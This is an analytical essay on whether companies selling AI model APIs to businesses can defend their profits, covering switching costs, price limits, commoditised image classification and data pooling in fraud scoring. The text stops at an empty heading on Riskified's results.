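# The defensibility of AI startups that sell model APIs to other businesses

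## What model API companies sell and what makes a business defensible

A model API lets one company's software send data to a machine-learning model that another company runs and receive a prediction or generated output in return. The vendor sells this access, the client buys it and builds it into a product, and the end user uses that product, often without knowing the vendor exists. Clients usually pay a fee per call or, for language models, per token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. This arrangement spares the client from training and running a model and the vendor from building a product for the public. But it also leaves the vendor without a direct relationship with the people whose data its model processes, which is the source of most doubts about whether such vendors can keep their profits.

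Image-classification APIs take a picture and return labels with a probability for each; a second-hand marketplace might use one to catch photographs of banned goods. Fraud-scoring APIs take the details of a payment or a new account and return a score for the risk of fraud. Ad-targeting APIs estimate how likely a person is to respond to a particular advertisement, which helps a publisher choose what to show or an advertiser decide what to bid. Recommendation APIs take a record of what someone has viewed or bought and return a ranked list of what to show next. Language-model APIs take text, and often images or files, and return new text, such as an answer, a summary or a block of code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. Roughly 80% of it came from enterprise customers who pay by usage, according to *Anthropic's S-1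 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

### One call from end to end

Suppose a shopper orders a pair of boots from an online shop that uses a fraud-scoring API. The shopper types a name, an address and a card number into the shop's checkout page. The shop's server sends the vendor's model the fields it needs, perhaps the order value, the age of the account and the location of the device, and the model returns a score, say 0.83. The shop's software compares the score with a threshold that the shop chose and declines the order, and the shopper gets a message with the shop's name on it.

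The shop sees the whole exchange, but the vendor sees only the fields the shop sends, and their contract determines whether the vendor may keep those fields or learn from them. The vendor knows even less about outcomes. If the shop accepts a fraudulent order, the cardholder's bank may reverse the payment weeks later, but the vendor finds out only if the shop reports it. If the shop turns away an honest customer, quite possibly nobody finds out. Clients of other model APIs also see outcomes that the vendor doesn't, though the delays differ. For example, the client's records show whether a visitor bought the recommended item, or whether a lawyer deleted the paragraph that the language model drafted.

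The client also sets the retail price, and its customers don't see the vendor's fee as a separate charge. For example, a software company might charge $60 a month for a drafting tool that uses a language model. It pays the vendor by the token and keeps what is left after its other costs. If the vendor cuts its fee, the client decides how much of the saving to pass on to users.

When an AI system fails, the shopper will most likely complain to the shop, since it is the only company in the chain whose name the shopper knows. The shop then has to work out, often on poor evidence, whether the vendor was at fault. Impink, Sako and Seamans (2024), in *Understanding How Startups Use AI-as-a-Service*, point out that responsibility is hard to assign because the cause may be a technical malfunction or a human error in the design and training of the model, and nobody can easily inspect what happened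 between input and output.

A model API vendor has no direct relationship with the end user and, depending on how it sells, may not fully control its relationship with the client either. Some vendors sell through a cloud marketplace, where a cloud-computing company lists their models and bills the client, or through a gateway, a service that gives clients one connection to many vendors' models. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales through their cloud marketplaces in 2025, according to McEachran's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts that share at 11% in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026.

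Anthropic keeps some control over its relationship with clients who buy through cloud companies. According to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article that relays Reuters' reading of the draft prospectus, Anthropic still sets the prices, is responsible for delivering the service, and may also have a direct contract with the client. It gives up about 16 cents of each dollar sold this way and some control over payment. Amazon and Google were due to collect 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025. The cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms while selling competing AI. A smaller, less well-known vendor would presumably have less bargaining power.

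### A good product and a defensible one

A good product is worth much more to the client than it costs, while a defensible business has a moat, meaning a lasting reason why rivals cannot compete away its profits. People often confuse the two because a vendor with a much better model than anyone else has both for as long as its lead lasts. But the client's satisfaction does not protect the vendor once a rival can satisfy the client equally well.

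Most young companies begin without a moat. In *Defensibility & Competition*, the investor Elad Gil argues that this is nearly true by definition, because if two to five people built the first version in six to twelve months, another small team can copy it. He allows for exceptions, such as products that only a couple of dozen people in the world know how to build. He also thinks founders should usually worry more about serving a need well than about defensibility, which tends to come later through sources such as integrations, long contracts and a broad set of features. That is sensible advice for a founder in the first year, but it does not establish that a company selling model outputs will gain this protection later. Gil himself warns that people tend to overstate data effects outside very large consumer products and certain narrow fields.

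One possible moat is the switching cost, which is what a client loses or must spend to replace a vendor. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces it to any investment that a buyer makes for one seller and would have to repeat for the next. For the boot shop, that might mean rewriting the code that calls the API, finding a new threshold for the new scores, and taking another supplier through legal and security review. Contracts can also raise switching costs. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes under terms that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, but Kahn also describes a push to move enterprises onto multi-year, non-cancellable deals that offer cheaper tokens in exchange for a minimum spend.

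A client can keep its switching costs low by multi-homing, which means using several competing vendors at once. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, both offer their users Claude alongside models from Anthropic's competitors (程, 2026, *Anthropic招股书，全招了*). Once a client has connected to several vendors, moving work between their models takes much less effort than adding a new vendor would.

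A product has a direct network effect when each user gains more from it as others adopt it, as with telephones. In an indirect network effect, the gain comes through a related market. When more people own a type of computer, for example, developers write more software for it, which benefits all the owners. A plain model API has no obvious direct network effect. The boot shop gains nothing when a furniture shop signs up with the same fraud vendor, unless the vendor uses the furniture shop's data to improve the boot shop's scores.

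Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, model competition between firms that can learn by pooling data from different customers or from the same customer's repeated usage. When the customers are businesses, the first is across-client learning, which improves the product for every client. The second is within-client learning, which uses one client's data to improve the product for that client. Across-client learning can help a vendor win new clients, while within-client learning acts more like a switching cost, because a new vendor would have to start without the client's history.

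A supplier could learn about a business customer from that customer's order records long before language models existed. Varian's *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* describes AmeriServe, which sold paper supplies to fast-food outlets. AmeriServe could use its order records to forecast what its customers would need better than they could themselves, so it began sending them order forms with recommended quantities filled in. Customers valued the service, and AmeriServe could charge for it. AmeriServe did this without any relationship with the people who ate at the outlets.

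### The most a vendor can charge

All of these ideas can go into a single inequality. Take a fixed period, such as a year, and measure everything in money. A client has reason to stay as long as the value it gets from its present vendor, minus that vendor's price, is at least as large as the value of the best substitute minus the substitute's price and the cost of switching. Rearranging the terms gives the highest price that the client will accept:

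price ≤ (value of this vendor − value of the best substitute) + price of the substitute + switching cost

The best substitute is the alternative that would leave the client best off after paying for it and for the switch. It could be a rival vendor's API, a model the client trains itself, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run under its licence.

Suppose the fraud API is worth $500,000 a year to the boot shop in prevented losses and rescued orders. The best rival API would be worth $450,000 a year and costs $50,000, and switching to it would cost another $80,000. The current vendor can then charge up to $180,000, which is the rival's $50,000 price plus the $50,000 difference in value and the $80,000 switching cost. At that price the shop keeps $320,000, the same amount it would keep in the first year if it switched. If the rival cut its price to $10,000,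 the most the current vendor could charge would fall to $140,000. If the rival also matched the current vendor's quality, that limit would fall to $90,000.

| Situation | Quality gap | Substitute's price | Switching cost | Price limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 | $180,000 |
| Substitute gets cheaper | $50,000 | $10,000 | $80,000 | $140,000 |
| Substitute also matches the quality | $0 | $10,000 | $80,000 | $90,000 |

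The API is worth $500,000 to the shop in every row, and the vendor gets no worse, but the amount it can charge falls by half. In the last row, $80,000 of the remaining $90,000 is switching cost, so a vendor in that position depends almost entirely on the client's reluctance to switch.

This is the most the vendor can charge, and it must still cover the vendor's computing costs. If competition has pushed the substitute's price down to cost, and both vendors have the same costs, the profit left at that limit is the quality gap plus the switching cost. *Recognizing Lock-In*, a set of course slides, gives nearly the same rule of thumb but also counts the rival's cost of winning the customer as part of the switching cost. Brandenburger and Stuart's *Value-Based Business Strategy* uses game theory to reach a related result. It shows that, under certain conditions, a firm cannot capture more than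 its "added value", and that it has none unless it differs in some way from other firms.

These limits may be too high, because the shop pays the $80,000 only once. A client that plans three years ahead would weigh it against three years of savings. Ignoring interest, the client's limit would fall from $180,000 to about $127,000 a year in the first row, and from $90,000 to about $37,000 in the last. A new client, which has nothing to switch from, would pay no more than $100,000 in the first row. Vendors therefore have a reason to charge little at first and more later, a pattern Klemperer calls "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

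A rival can also offer to pay for the move. In *Switching Costs*, Shapiro and Varian (1998) analyze this case for identical internet providers. Each offers the others' customers an introductory discount, and competition drives the discount up until it equals the switching cost, s. If competition also drives lifetime profit to zero, the regular price settles at p = c + rs/(1 + r), where c is the cost of service per period and r is the interest rate for that period. If s is $80,000 and interest is 10% a year, the markup is about $7,300 a year. The present value of those markups is $80,000, the same as the discount the provider gave to win the customer.

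Klemperer's survey finds that switching costs raise profits in most theoretical models, partly because firms with locked-in customers compete less hard for each other's. But Klemperer also says that there is little convincing empirical evidence, so it seems wiser to treat a switching cost as a way for a vendor to keep its existing clients than as proof that winning them was profitable.

Learning from data increases the first term of the inequality. Hagiu and Wright (2020) stress in an earlier draft of their paper that it raises what customers are willing to pay, whereas traditional learning-by-doing lowers the cost of production. The limit is the most a vendor can charge, which does not mean the vendor should charge that much. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why the Highest Price Isn't the Best Price* warns business suppliers that charging whatever the market will bear can weaken their relationships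 with customers.

### Four views of the same vendor

The most pessimistic view is that a model API has no lasting protection, because rivals and open-weight models catch up in quality, their prices fall, and clients switch when it benefits them. Whether this is right depends a good deal on how often business clients switch.

Others hold that data pooled from many clients protects the vendor, because learning from all of it lets the vendor repeatedly regain its lead. This protection depends on how much the model still improves as more client data comes in, and on whether contracts and the law allow the vendor to learn from that data.

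The third view is that integration and accountability keep clients from leaving even when models are similar. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months, while switching costs do not erode in the same way. The evidence on switching is as directly relevant to this claim as to the pessimistic one.

The last view is that whoever has the direct relationship with end users keeps the profit. The boot shop could replace its fraud vendor overnight without shoppers noticing, so it has the stronger position in price negotiations. People disagree about whether clients, distributors and suppliers can in practice do without the vendor, and whether AI companies that sell directly to consumers are any harder to displace.

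## The view that a model API has no lasting protection

The pessimistic view rests on how easily a client can compare vendors. Image-labelling APIs all work in much the same way, so a second-hand marketplace can test several on its own data. It might send two vendors 5,000 photographs that its staff have already sorted into allowed and banned, then count the mistakes. At a dollar per 1,000 images, that costs $5 per vendor. If one vendor catches 96% of the banned goods and the other 95%, the first can charge only as much extra as that percentage point is worth. The marketplace can repeat the test whenever another vendor appears. On this view, the vendors' accuracy converges because they all read the same published research, and the price falls until it barely covers the cost of computing.

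This reasoning depends on there being a right answer that the client can check quickly. The boot shop waits weeks to learn which orders were fraudulent, and a lawyer may be happy with any of several drafts. Image classification meets these conditions much better, so if margins have survived there, the argument is doubtful for other tasks too.

### From investors' essays to a leaked memo

Bradford Cross, an entrepreneur and investor, made an early version of the case in a blog post of March 3, 2017, which is linked from a reader's post, *Five AI Startup Predictions for 2017 by Bradford Cross*. Cross predicted that deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition, would become a commodity, and that "MLaaS" (machine learning as a service, then a common name for selling model APIs) would die "a second death". downes.ca's *Bots go bust* (2017) quotes the reasoning that companies that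 know what they are doing use open-source software, and the rest will never get anything to work, even with an API. The second claim now looks wrong, since many ordinary companies use model APIs. The first, that the most capable clients can do without a vendor, is still central to the pessimistic view.

Casado and Lauten (2019), two investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *The Empty Promise of Data Moats* that having data rivals lack is usually weak protection. Each new batch of data overlaps more with what the company already has, so useful additions cost more to find and improve the product less. In their example, a customer-support chatbot studied by Arun Chaganty of Eloquent Labs, the first 20% of the effort covered about 20% of what customers asked, and coverage levelled off near 40%. A rival can therefore catch up on the common questions while the leader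 spends more and more on rare ones. Casado and Lauten allowed for exceptions, such as credit bureaus with data that others cannot get. The 40% ceiling is out of date, because current language models can answer many messy questions that no support transcript contains. But this gives the company with the transcripts little advantage, since its rivals can use the same models.

The most famous statement of the view is a memo that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated inside the company in early April 2023, according to *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023). *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) published the memo on May 4, with a note that Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it. Sernau's evidence was a few weeks of work by outsiders after the weights of LLaMA, Meta's language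 model, leaked in March. Outsiders could adapt the model for about $100 with a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. In one test, people preferred Koala, a chatbot adapted from LLaMA, to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. Sernau concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable in quality.

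The test was weak evidence for that conclusion, because it counted a tie as a success. Another of the chatbots, Vicuna, had learned from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so it depended partly on the product it was supposed to overtake. People have also paid for closed models, as Anthropic's revenue shows. Sernau was closer to right about how soon outsiders would match any particular model. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026), which restates the critics' case before disputing it, says the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The critics conclude that models are interchangeable goods whose price will fall to the cost of running them, and that this cost is itself heading toward zero.

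### What happened to image classification

Matthew Zeiler founded Clarifai in 2013. According to the company's *The Enterprise AI Platform*, it took the top five places in image classification at that year's ImageNet competition, a contest in recognizing photographs. But the contest was public, so rivals knew what score they had to beat.

Google opened its Cloud Vision API to everyone on February 18, 2016. The API used the technology behind Google Photos, and thousands of companies had already tried it in a preview (Ramanathan, 2016, *Google Cloud Vision API enters Beta, open to all to try!*). One was PhotoFy, a photo-editing app that moderated over 150,000 photos a day and used the API to flag violent and adult content. In November, Google announced a price cut of about 80% for large-scale deployments, which it could afford because it now ran the service on chips of its own design (Craft,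 2016, *Google Cloud Machine Learning family grows with new API, editions and pricing*). Two weeks later, on November 30, Amazon announced its own image service, Rekognition (Fortune, 2016), so in less than ten months two of the world's largest companies had started selling what Clarifai sold.

The table gives list prices for basic labels. According to 9to5Google, the 2016 figure applied only above five million images, so the right comparison is Google's high-volume price in 2019, which comes from Google Cloud. The Amazon prices come from a conference talk by Hornsby (2017), AWS's *Amazon Rekognition reduces pricing of all Image APIs by up to 38%* (2021) and AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*.

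| Date | Vendor | Images per month | Price per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Google | Above 5 million | $2.00 |
| 2017 | Amazon | First million | $1.00 |
| April 2019 | Google | 5 million to 20 million | $1.00 |
| Before November 2021 | Amazon | Above 100 million | $0.40 |
| From November 2021 | Amazon | Above 35 million | $0.25 |
| July 2026 | Amazon | First million | $1.00 |
| July 2026 | Amazon | Above 35 million | $0.25 |

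Amazon's 2021 price cut reduced the monthly bill for 120 million images from $70,200 to $43,450, but it did not help small clients. A marketplace that labels 2.5 million images a month would have paid Amazon $2,200 in 2017 and would pay the same in 2026. The commodity argument does not easily explain this, because computing became far cheaper in those nine years and competition should have lowered the price. Perhaps small clients don't shop around, or perhaps they get discounts that a price list doesn't show. Either way, Amazon's ability to hold its price is weak evidence that a startup could do the same, because a startup cannot count on clients who already buy their storage and servers from it.

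Building a classifier could already be cheap before general models removed much of the remaining work. In one of Amazon's pricing examples, a vacation website trains a custom model to spot billiard tables and ocean views for $10.20. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021 with downloadable weights, could sort photographs into categories that a user described in words, without training for that task. Today's multimodal models, which take both text and images, can follow a whole written policy. If one image uses about 1,000 tokens, 1,000 images would cost about 52 cents at the average price that, according to Nicolas, clients of the gateway OpenRouter paid for closed models in October 2026. That is roughly half of Amazon's entry price. The average covers all kinds of work, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that a client can now get a far more flexible classifier for about the price of a basic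 one.

Clarifai moved away from image recognition. In December 2025 it announced that it was hosting another company's open-weight language models, with connections that matched OpenAI's format for easy integration. In May 2026 the cloud company Nebius hired Clarifai's core engineering and research team, bought patents and licensed its technology for running models efficiently. The license did not include Clarifai's "legacy computer vision models", according to Nebius (2026). In October the cloud company Prime Intellect bought Moondream, a younger vision startup, largely for technology that makes models run faster, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle*. These are only two deals, and the founders may have done well out of them. But both buyers mainly wanted the engineering used to run models, which offers little encouragement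 to a startup that sells image labels.

Narrower products still fetch higher prices. Amazon charges $15 per 1,000 checks for face liveness, which tests whether a selfie video shows a real person rather than a mask or a recording. Google charges $4.50 per 1,000 images for matching photographs to a shop's catalog, according to Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing*. Moderation is less protected than it might seem. In 2019, Google already gave its explicit-content check free to clients who bought labels, and Amazon lets clients adapt its moderation model with as few as 20 annotated images. A moderation specialist presumably has to make its money from work around the classifier, such as interpreting a client's rules, reviewing hard cases and handling appeals. The Nebius license also excluded Clarifai's programs for the US government and military, which may mean they were worth keeping.

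### How far competition pushes prices down

The extreme case is what economists call Bertrand competition. Suppose two vendors sell equally accurate image labels. Both charge $1 per 1,000 images and spend 20 cents of that on computing. If one drops its price to 95 cents, every client that compares prices will move to it. The other then goes to 90 cents, and so on until both charge 20 cents. Neither can now raise its price without losing all its clients, and neither earns anything toward the cost of training its model. This result depends on the strong assumptions that the products are identical, each vendor has enough capacity to serve every client, and clients can switch for free.

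Open-weight language models come close to meeting the first condition, because several companies can host the same model, yet their prices vary widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) compared hosts around the end of 2024. Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, cost $0.20 per million tokens from the cheapest host, about $0.70 from the median one and $2.90 from the most expensive. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and some alter a model slightly to make it cheaper to run. Many employees also use whichever cloud provider their company already has a contract with. List prices don't show how much each host sells, so the expensive ones may have few customers. On this evidence, margins need not vanish even when the model is identical, but the extra money may well go to companies with existing contracts, as it seems to with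 image labels.

Meanwhile, the price of any fixed level of quality keeps falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and within 18 months that had fallen about 750-fold, to 0.04 cents. A vendor whose own costs fall as fast as its prices can keep the same percentage margin. But after a year of 13-fold price cuts, a client that paid $130,000 a year would pay $10,000 for the same work, so the vendor would need 13 times the usage, or something better to sell, to keep its revenue from falling.

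Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, start from the opposite extreme, a single seller with no competitors. The seller cannot see how much each buyer values the model, so it designs a menu of plans that leads buyers to sort themselves. In one version of the model, a buyer has a share s of all possible tasks and values accuracy on each of them at w. Its demand then comes down to one number:

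θ = w · s^(1 − α − β)

Here α and β measure how much the results improve with more input and output tokens. If they add up to 0.5, the seller can treat a buyer with four times as many tasks the same as one that values each task twice as much. This makes pricing manageable because the seller can rank very different buyers on a single scale.

In *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), Smolin explains what happens when a cheap open model enters the market. Buyers who place a low value on the model take the open one, while those who value it highly stay with the premium product. The incumbent does best to cut prices for those in between, who might otherwise leave or split their work. It loses some customers and earns less from others, but still profits from the rest. This fits a vendor whose model is clearly better. It applies much less to a startup whose classifier is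 no better than the free one, because even the clients who value it most have no reason to stay.

Smolin also notes that the large labs charge developers the same price per token regardless of volume, and takes this to mean that they are putting growth ahead of profit for now. A pessimist could see these prices, which are also falling, as a sign of competition. Anthropic's more recent push for minimum-spend contracts with cheaper tokens fits Smolin's account better because, according to the theory, this is one of the plans a seller should use if it wants profit.

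### Staying ahead instead

Nicolas argues that an AI company can survive even though each of its models soon becomes a commodity. Anthropic and OpenAI release new models about every eight weeks, and open models take roughly twice that long to catch up, so by the time a free model matches one of theirs, they are selling a better one. In October 2026, OpenRouter's clients still paid about six times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. Analysts who have read Anthropic's prospectus estimate its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at between 65% and 85%, depending on how they treat payments to cloud companies and the computing for free users. Margins that high are hard to reconcile with the idea that models are commodities.

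A lead can be very profitable while it lasts. MIRI's rough estimate is that OpenAI sold the original GPT-4 at somewhere between one and ten times the marginal cost of running it. But the price of that level of capability fell by about 90% in its first 16 months on the market, according to Toulouse School of Economics. A vendor that lives this way has to keep paying for the next model, and gross margin leaves out most of that expense. If a lead brings in an extra profit of m a month and lasts L months, the strategy pays only when

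m × L ≥ D

where D is the cost of developing the next model, including the attempts that fail.

Suppose a vision startup labels 200 million images a month and, because its model is better than its rivals', earns 50 cents per 1,000 images above its computing costs, or $100,000 a month. If rivals catch up after four months, the lead is worth $400,000. Over the same period, eight engineers on $200,000 a year would cost $533,000, before any spending on data or computing power. A lab with the same four-month lead and an extra profit of $1 billion a month could spend $4 billion on its next model. The cost of improving a model depends little on how many clients will use it, so the company with more sales can afford far more improvement.

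A startup can save money by fine-tuning someone else's open model, perhaps for a few hundred dollars, as the outsiders in Sernau's memo did. But its rivals can do the same, and they all get each better open model on the day it comes out. A startup with a small budget can plausibly stay ahead only if its improvements come from something its rivals cannot download or buy, and the usual candidate is the data that passes through its API.

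## The view that data pooled from many clients protects the vendor

On this view, a fraud vendor stays ahead of rivals because it has a record of which orders at hundreds of shops turned out to be fraudulent. A rival that downloads the same open-weight model still lacks that record. Each new client adds orders, more orders make the fraud scores more accurate, and better scores win more clients. Riskified, a New York-listed fraud-prevention company, describes this as a "powerful flywheel effect" in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 20-F*).

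Fraud scoring is about the most favorable case for this view. Fraud is rare and fraudsters keep changing their methods, so a vendor needs a lot of recent data. A rival image classifier, by contrast, has plenty of time to catch up, because a billiard table looks the same from one year to the next.

### How an order becomes training data

Suppose someone orders boots from the shop described earlier. The vendor's model might use the location of the bank that issued the card and whether the card has appeared at other clients. It might also use the device's location and the number of different cards people have used on it. A delivery address that belongs to a parcel-forwarding company is riskier than one that matches the card's billing address. The shopper's behavior also matters, such as whether they paste in a card number within seconds or spend ten minutes comparing sizes. Riskified's models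 analyze hundreds of attributes for each order.

The right threshold for the resulting score depends on what the shop stands to gain and lose. Suppose the score is an accurate probability of fraud, p. The boots sell for $200 and cost the shop $120, so an honest order earns $80. A fraudulent order costs $140, because the shop loses the boots and pays a $20 dispute fee. The shop should accept the order when

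(1 − p) × $80 > p × $140

which holds for any score below about 0.36. An electronics shop that earns $20 on an honest order and loses $200 on a fraudulent one should accept only scores below 0.09. Some vendors, including Riskified, usually make the decision themselves and reimburse the client if they approve a fraudulent order.

If the shop accepts an order placed with a stolen card, the bank reverses the payment. The vendor uses this reversal, called a chargeback, to label the order as fraud. At Riskified, more than 90% of chargebacks arrive within 90 days of the purchase. Some labels are wrong because people dispute purchases they made. A declined order never gets a label, but having many clients helps because the boot shop will accept some orders that the electronics shop would decline. The vendor can use the outcomes of those orders to improve its scores for both shops.

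A single shop also sees too few frauds to learn much from them. Suppose the boot shop takes 20,000 orders a year, and 60 of them, or 0.3%, are fraudulent. In 100 of the orders, the shopper opened an account that day and asked for delivery to a parcel forwarder. The true risk for such orders is 0.9%, three times the average. But the shop would see only about one fraud among the 100 on average, and has a 40% chance of seeing none, so it cannot tell that the combination is risky. A vendor with 1,000 similar shops would see about 900 frauds in 100,000 such orders, and the average rate would produce only 300, a difference far too large to be chance.

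Pooling also connects events that look harmless on their own. Suppose someone uses the same phone to buy sunglasses from one shop on Monday, concert tickets from another on Tuesday and headphones from a third on Wednesday, with a different name and card each time. On Thursday they use it under a fourth name at the boot shop, which has no record of the phone. A vendor that serves all four shops can see that one phone has been used with four names in four days, and can raise the score before any chargeback arrives.

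### How large the pool has to be

The vendor can make this connection only if some of the earlier purchases were at its clients. Suppose a fraudster has made five purchases with one device, and each independently has a probability s of being at one of the vendor's clients, where s is the vendor's share of online orders. The probability that all five were somewhere else is (1 − s)^5, so the vendor has seen the device before with probability

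1 − (1 − s)^5

The table also shows the probability that the vendor has seen at least one of the two oldest purchases. This is the relevant figure if the vendor needs a confirmed fraud and only those two are old enough to have produced chargebacks.

| Vendor's share of orders | Has seen any of the five purchases | Has seen either of the two oldest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2.5% | 12% | 5% |
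| 10% | 41% | 19% |
| 20% | 67% | 36% |
| 50% | 97% | 75% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 96% |

One more percentage point in a vendor's share of orders raises the probability of having seen the device by about 3.3 points at a share of 10%, but by only 0.3 points at 50%. A startup with 1% of orders is at a serious disadvantage, but two vendors with half the market each would each recognize the device 97% of the time. The pool therefore protects established vendors from newcomers much better than from each other. The advantage of size persists at higher shares when the vendor needs confirmed frauds, as the last column shows.

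Riskified reviewed $155 billion of orders in 2025, which it puts at about 2.5% of global e-commerce. At that share, it would have seen the fraudster's device only 12% of the time. The true figure could well be higher, because fraudsters don't choose shops at random. If they prefer tickets and electronics, and Riskified has many clients that sell these, it will see their devices more often. The figure could also be lower, because a careful fraudster changes devices.

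A vendor with a modest pool of data may be better at recognizing honest shoppers than fraudsters, because honest shoppers have longer order histories. If a shopper has placed 40 online orders, a vendor with a 2.5% share has about a 64% chance of having seen at least one. Riskified has repeat histories for more than a billion consumers. A vendor with this information can approve good orders that a cautious shop would have declined, even if it has no record of most repeat fraudsters.

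### When an incumbent keeps its lead

In Hagiu and Wright's basic model, an incumbent and an entrant compete on price in every period, and all customers choose whichever offers them more. Each product has a basic value, v, and an added value from learning, f(N), where N is the number of periods in which the firm has already won the customers. The value from learning rises with N until the firm has learned all it can. Either firm may sell below cost to win customers, because their data will make its product more valuable in later periods.

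The model's condition for winning is easier to read if all of a firm's present and future learning goes into one number:

L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + …]

Here δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which measures how much a dollar next period is worth today. L is a weighted average of what the firm's learning would be worth if it won every period from now on, with earlier periods counting for more. The incumbent keeps its lead when

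v(incumbent) + L(incumbent) > v(entrant) + L(entrant)

Suppose an incumbent fraud vendor's data is worth $100,000 a year to a client, and the vendor has nothing more to learn. An entrant's data is worth nothing at first, but would be worth $60,000 a year after one year and $100,000 after two. With δ at 0.9, the entrant's L is $86,400. It can win if its product is otherwise worth $13,600 a year more than the incumbent's, even though its data starts out worth $100,000 a year less. If catching up took ten years of equal steps, its product would need to be worth about $41,400 a year more. If a better algorithm raised the value of its data to $120,000 a year after two years, the entrant would win with no other advantage.

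These figures make entry look easier than it is, because in the model a firm that wins gets every customer immediately. A real fraud startup has to sign up shops one at a time, so it would learn much more slowly, and it needs investors to cover its losses in the meantime. Still, a data lead seems to be worth only as much as the time and money a capable rival would need to catch up.

The shape of the learning curve determines how long that takes. If most of the improvement comes from the first batch of data, a rival can get close quickly, as Casado and Lauten argued. Hagiu and Wright also examine an S-shaped curve, on which data is useless until a firm has a minimum amount, then steadily improves the product up to a ceiling. Before either firm reaches its minimum, the one closer to its own is ahead, so an entrant that needs less data can lead an incumbent that has more.

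When two firms' products improve with data along the same S-shaped curve, progress that helps both equally can still favor one of them. If neither has enough data for a useful product, bringing both closer to that minimum helps the incumbent, which will benefit from its lead sooner. Once both products are improving, further progress helps the entrant because it brings both firms closer to the point where more data stops improving the product, leaving the incumbent less time to benefit from its lead. A public dataset of frauds would probably help an entrant in this way in a market with several mature vendors.

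### Whose data improves whose product

The condition for winning is the same whether a vendor learns across clients or within each client. But Hagiu and Wright show that the winner earns more from across-client learning, as long as one of the vendors still has something to learn. When a vendor learns within each client, a client knows that using the vendor today will make it harder to leave tomorrow, and asks for a lower price in return. A small client has no reason to do this when learning is across clients, because its own choice hardly affects how good either vendor will be next year.

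Large business clients don't fit that assumption. Riskified's three largest merchants accounted for 25% of its revenue in 2025, and presumably for a good part of its data. A merchant that large knows the vendor's product would be worse without its data, and may also realize that the data is helping competitors. It can demand a discount for both reasons. The model therefore probably overstates how much a vendor could earn from pooled data when a few clients supply much of it.

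Clients may not benefit from the winner's progress either. In the basic model, the winner raises its price to capture all the value it adds by learning. As the winner gets further ahead, the other firm may also stop pricing below cost to compete, which leaves clients worse off. Forcing the incumbent to share its data can help clients, but not always, because an entrant that expects to receive the data soon has less reason to offer discounts now.

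Clients' beliefs matter when the product keeps improving after they buy it. A shop that signs a one-year contract with a fraud vendor wants to know how many other shops will join during the year, because their orders will improve the scores it receives. If every shop expects the others to choose the incumbent, the incumbent can win even when the entrant would have offered more value. The entrant is then one period of learning behind, which hurts it most when it is new and still has a lot to learn. Combining within-client and across-client learning creates a similar problem even when the product is free. Fraud vendors therefore have a good reason to advertise the size of their networks, apart from the effect of size on accuracy.

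### Why data usually protects less than a network

Ordinary network effects tend to be stronger than those from pooled data. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, uses the classified-advertising site Craigslist to explain why. Craigslist has no ratings or reviews, and people can leave it easily, but a seller who leaves alone will find few buyers elsewhere. In 2021 it had revenue of about $660 million, around 50 employees and a margin above 90%. A shop, by contrast, can change its fraud vendor without persuading other shops to follow, as long as the new vendor's scores are already good enough.

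Improving a product with data also costs more than improving it by adding users. A marketplace becomes more useful whenever someone joins, with little effort from the company. A company that learns from data has to collect, clean and secure it, improve its models, and often pay people to check the results. According to Hagiu, fully automatic loops such as Google search are rare. He lists credit scoring among the naturally weak loops, where use of the product reveals little useful information or reveals it very slowly. Fraud scoring has a similar delay, but the wait of up to 90 days for a chargeback is much shorter than the years it takes to see whether someone repays a loan.

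The other weakness is that rivals can often find a substitute for the data. Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* discusses VAAK, a Tokyo startup that used 100,000 hours of surveillance footage to train software that spots shoplifters. Other startups could get similar footage fairly easily, so VAAK's protection depended on how much more it could learn from each new shop. Better algorithms can also make data less important. Speech-recognition software once had to learn each user's voice and became more accurate the longer that person used it. Later systems, trained on existing databases, could understand almost anyone, and many companies could offer the same service.

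Fraud scoring avoids some of these problems. No public record shows what someone bought on a particular phone yesterday, and a better general model would not supply that information. A rival can copy a feature it sees on a screen, but it can't see which combinations of signals changed a fraud score. Ng, in *How to Build AI Startups Part 2*, argues that data protects a company best when rare cases make up much of the work, or when the data keeps changing. Fraud meets both conditions, but changing data can also help entrants. Old fraud records lose value as methods change, so the incumbent's ten-year archive may matter less than its orders from the last few months, and an entrant with enough current orders does not need to rebuild the archive.

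### Riskified's results

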